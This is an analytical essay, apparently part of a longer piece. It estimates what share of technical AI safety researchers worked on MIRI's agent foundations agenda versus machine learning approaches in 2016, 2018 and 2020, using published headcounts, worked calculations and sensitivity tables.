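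Christiano, then at OpenAI, is easier to classify. Judged by what it studied, his work was ML-based, because amplification is a way of training machine learning systems. His approach was theoretical, and he argued at length from first principles about problems that nobody could yet test. Soares singled him out as someone outside MIRI who was working directly on the core of alignment, and MIRI credited him and Yudkowsky with many of the initial ideas behind its machine learning agenda.

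The shortcut is most likely to miscount independent theorists. Kosoy, for example, was a research associate of MIRI, not a staff member, so the shortcut either counts her as a machine learning researcher, if Mindermann included her among his 37, or omits her. Demski also did significant work as an associate before he joined the staff. Some academics with no tie to MIRI did related research too. Leech mentions the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who applied game theory and the theory of collective choice to AI.

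Probably few people outside MIRI worked on agent foundations in 2018. Larks thought that few others would produce such work, even among those concerned about advanced AI. But by 2020, four of the six works he tagged as agent foundations came from other organisations, so the shortcut is safer for 2018 than for the end of the decade.

### The end of 2016

Farquhar found seven research fellows at MIRI and between 3.5 and 7 FTE at the three companies, depending on how one reads his figures. If all of MIRI worked on agent foundations, its share of these four groups was:

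- low end: 7 ÷ (7 + 7) = 50%
- high end: 7 ÷ (7 + 3.5) = 67%

If half of MIRI's research was on machine learning, the share falls by half:

- low end: 3.5 ÷ 14 = 25%
- high end: 3.5 ÷ 10.5 = 33%

The lower pair is more plausible for this date than for any other, because Taylor and LaVictoire had not yet left. Counting the people MIRI named gives a slightly higher result. If Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch were three of the seven fellows and the other four worked on agent foundations, the share was between 4 ÷ 14 = 29% and 4 ÷ 10.5 = 38%. About a third is a reasonable estimate for the four groups together.

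This share is too high for the whole field, which also included university researchers. Adding one machine learning researcher for each of Farquhar's 20 academic projects brings the total to 32 or 33, which makes all of MIRI 21% or 22% of the field and half of MIRI 11%. If the project leaders spent only a fifth of their week on safety, they add 4 full-time equivalents instead, which makes all of MIRI 41% to 44% of the field and half of MIRI 21% to 22%.

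Farquhar's spending figures point to a similar range. MIRI's budget of $1.75 million was 38% of the $4.66 million he recorded for technical work in 2016, and half the budget was 19%. Spending is only a rough guide to staff numbers, but these figures do include the universities.

### September 2018

Mindermann counted 37 researchers with a safety focus, apart from those at MIRI. MIRI had 12 or 13 research staff that month. In November, MIRI said that it had gained two since its previous fundraiser, which fits either number. Treating all of MIRI as agent foundations and everyone else as machine learning gives:

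- with 12 at MIRI: 12 ÷ 49 = 24%
- with 13 at MIRI: 13 ÷ 50 = 26%

The next table shows how this share changes with the number of people counted at MIRI and with the inclusion of Mindermann's 38 part-time researchers, all counted as machine learning researchers. The rows for 10 and 20 are illustrative, and the row for 8 leaves out MIRI's four engineers.

| Researchers at MIRI | Without part-timers | Part-timers at a quarter of their time | Part-timers at half of their time |
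|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18% | 15% | 13% |
| 10 | 21% | 18% | 15% |
| 12 | 24% | 21% | 18% |
| 13 | 26% | 22% | 19% |
| 20 | 35% | 30% | 26% |

Agent foundations stays well below half in every cell, even with a figure for MIRI that is far too high for 2018.

The part-timers may not all have worked on machine learning, though. If they split the same way as the main group, including them wouldn't change the agent foundations share. If half of them worked on agent foundations, including them would raise that share from 24% to between 29% and 32%. Many were probably academics with other research to do, so most of them more likely worked on machine learning, but Mindermann didn't say.

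Counting interns would also have raised the share that summer. MIRI's research interns concentrated on "tiling agents", a standard topic in agent foundations about how an agent can build a successor it has good reason to trust. Adding the seven MIRI and five CHAI participants in that August's workshop to the main group gives 19 ÷ 61 = 31%. This leaves out interns at the companies, who would have lowered the share.

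#### A third category

With only two categories, every theorist has to be counted under either machine learning or agent foundations. In Rice's table of agendas, 14 of the 21 people are neither on one of MIRI's agendas nor Kosoy, and those 14 include the theorists Drexler and Armstrong. Two in 14 of Mindermann's 37 is about five people. Ten would be a generous figure that also allows for the more theoretical researchers at CHAI. The table below uses both five and ten, with 12 research staff at MIRI.

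| Who goes into the third category | Agent foundations | Third category | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 (24%) | 0 | 37 (76%) |
| MIRI's four engineers | 8 (16%) | 4 (8%) | 37 (76%) |
| The engineers and five theorists elsewhere | 8 (16%) | 9 (18%) | 32 (65%) |
| The engineers and ten theorists elsewhere | 8 (16%) | 14 (29%) | 27 (55%) |
| The same, plus Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares | 5 (10%) | 17 (35%) | 27 (55%) |

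Adding a third category reduces both groups, but agent foundations loses a larger share of its people. In the last row, it has fewer than half of its original 12 people, while machine learning still has almost three quarters of its 37. Grouping all theory together would have the opposite effect. Theory would then include everyone at MIRI and ten theorists elsewhere, for a total of 22 of the 49 people, or 45%.

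The middle rows probably describe the field best. In them, a clear majority worked on machine learning, about one person in six worked on agent foundations, and a similar or larger share did work that fits neither label.

#### Whether the share fell between 2016 and 2018

By the simplest calculation, the agent foundations share fell from more than half to about a quarter in less than two years. Much of that fall is because Farquhar covered only four groups, while Mindermann tried to include everyone.

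MIRI's share of the field probably fell after 2016, but by less than the simple comparison suggests. For its share to have already been 24% at the end of 2016, 22 people would have to have been working full-time on technical safety elsewhere. Farquhar found five or six at the companies, on the most likely reading of his figures. The other 16 or 17 would have to have been at FHI, CHAI and other universities, or working independently. That isn't impossible, since the Future of Life Institute's grants could have supported some students full-time, but CHAI had barely started and FHI had done little technical work in the preceding years.

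The number of people working on agent foundations may well have grown in the same period, though the number working on machine learning grew faster. If about half of MIRI's seven fellows worked on agent foundations in 2016, that was three or four people, compared with eight in the middle rows for 2018.

#### The figures for 2020

No count for 2020 separates MIRI from the rest of the field, so any estimate of its share has to combine two sources. MIRI expected to have 20 research staff in February 2020. McAleese's straight-line method gives 107 researchers for the whole field that year, including 13.6 at MIRI. Replacing the 13.6 with MIRI's own figure of 20 raises the total to 113 and gives MIRI a share of 18%, which again includes its engineers.

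The same 20 people at MIRI are another reason to doubt the date of Vox's figure. If only 50 people worked full-time on technical safety in 2020, MIRI employed 40% of them and the other 30 worked elsewhere. But Mindermann had already found 37 people outside MIRI in 2018. Either Vox used a much stricter definition or its figure describes 2018.

### Which choices matter most

The next table starts from 12 people at MIRI and 37 elsewhere, a share of 24%, and changes one choice at a time.

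| Choice | Agent foundations share |
|---|---|
| Add 840 academics in adjacent areas | 1% |
| Add them at an 80% discount, as 168 people | 6% |
| Move four or seven of MIRI's staff to a third category | 16% or 10% |
| Add the part-timers at a quarter or half of their time | 21% or 18% |
| Remove five duplicates from the 37 | 27% |

Adjacent academics affect the totals by far the most, but they are also the least certain addition, because the 840 comes from invented values. Almost all of academic AI counts as machine learning, so including them in effect settles the answer in favor of machine learning, whatever the safety groups worked on.

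The second choice that affects the agent foundations share is how to classify MIRI's staff. In 2018 this changes the share by 8 to 14 percentage points. The effect is much larger at the end of 2016, when MIRI had at least half of the people in the four groups. Moving half of its staff to machine learning lowers the share for that year by 25 to 33 points. A mistake about MIRI's research can therefore create a false trend. If MIRI is split according to the plan of "about half" in 2016 but counted entirely as agent foundations in 2018, the share looks almost unchanged, at 25–33% in Farquhar's groups and 24% in Mindermann's list. If all of MIRI is counted as agent foundations in both years, the share appears to fall sharply.

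Counting the part-timers changes the result by 4 to 7 points if they all worked on machine learning. It changes the size of the field much more than its division between agendas, because every part-timer adds to the total regardless of what they studied.

Duplicates matter least. The table counts five, on the assumption that Mindermann's list repeated names about as often as AI Watch's staff lists, where 14% of entries are repeats. He was counting individuals, so the true number was probably lower. Removing one repeated name from the 37 would raise the share by only half a percentage point.

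### The largest agenda and the majority of researchers

In February 2017, Farquhar called MIRI's technical agenda "the largest coherent research project" in the field, even though several others had appeared. MIRI's size is good evidence for this, since it had about twice as many researchers as DeepMind, the next largest group. But the claim doesn't imply that most safety researchers worked on agent foundations. Farquhar also thought that more people needed to learn to lead research on the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which suggests that this agenda did not yet have many established leaders.

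The weak point is that he wrote as if MIRI had one agenda, when by then it had two. If its staff divided equally between them, three or four people worked on agent foundations, about as many as were on DeepMind's whole safety team. Agent foundations could still have been the largest single agenda, because there is no evidence that everyone on DeepMind's team was working on the same one, but it would have had only one or two more people than the next largest.

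Agent foundations may still have been the largest agenda in 2018. Excluding MIRI's own, Rice's table has ten machine learning agendas, six with people listed and four without. Mindermann's 37 people would average fewer than four per agenda across those ten, compared with eight to twelve on agent foundations. They can't have been spread evenly, though, because CHAI alone had the equivalent of 8 to 11 researchers, by Daniel Filan's estimate, and several of its topics were closely related ways of learning what people want. Whether agent foundations was still the largest depends on whether one counts those topics as a single agenda.

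The word "coherent" also fits MIRI less well in later years. At the end of 2019, MIRI wrote that its mathematical research in particular followed the views of individual researchers, who weren't expected to agree about the problem. Demski, for example, had moved from traditional decision theory towards theories of learning.

The conclusion that most dedicated researchers worked outside agent foundations by 2018 depends much less on definitions. Even if all 12 research staff at MIRI worked on agent foundations, another 13 of the 37 researchers elsewhere, or about one in three, would have had to work on it to make a majority of the 49. Leaving out MIRI's engineers raises that number to 17, or almost half. Judging by Larks's reading of the field, far fewer researchers outside MIRI worked on it.
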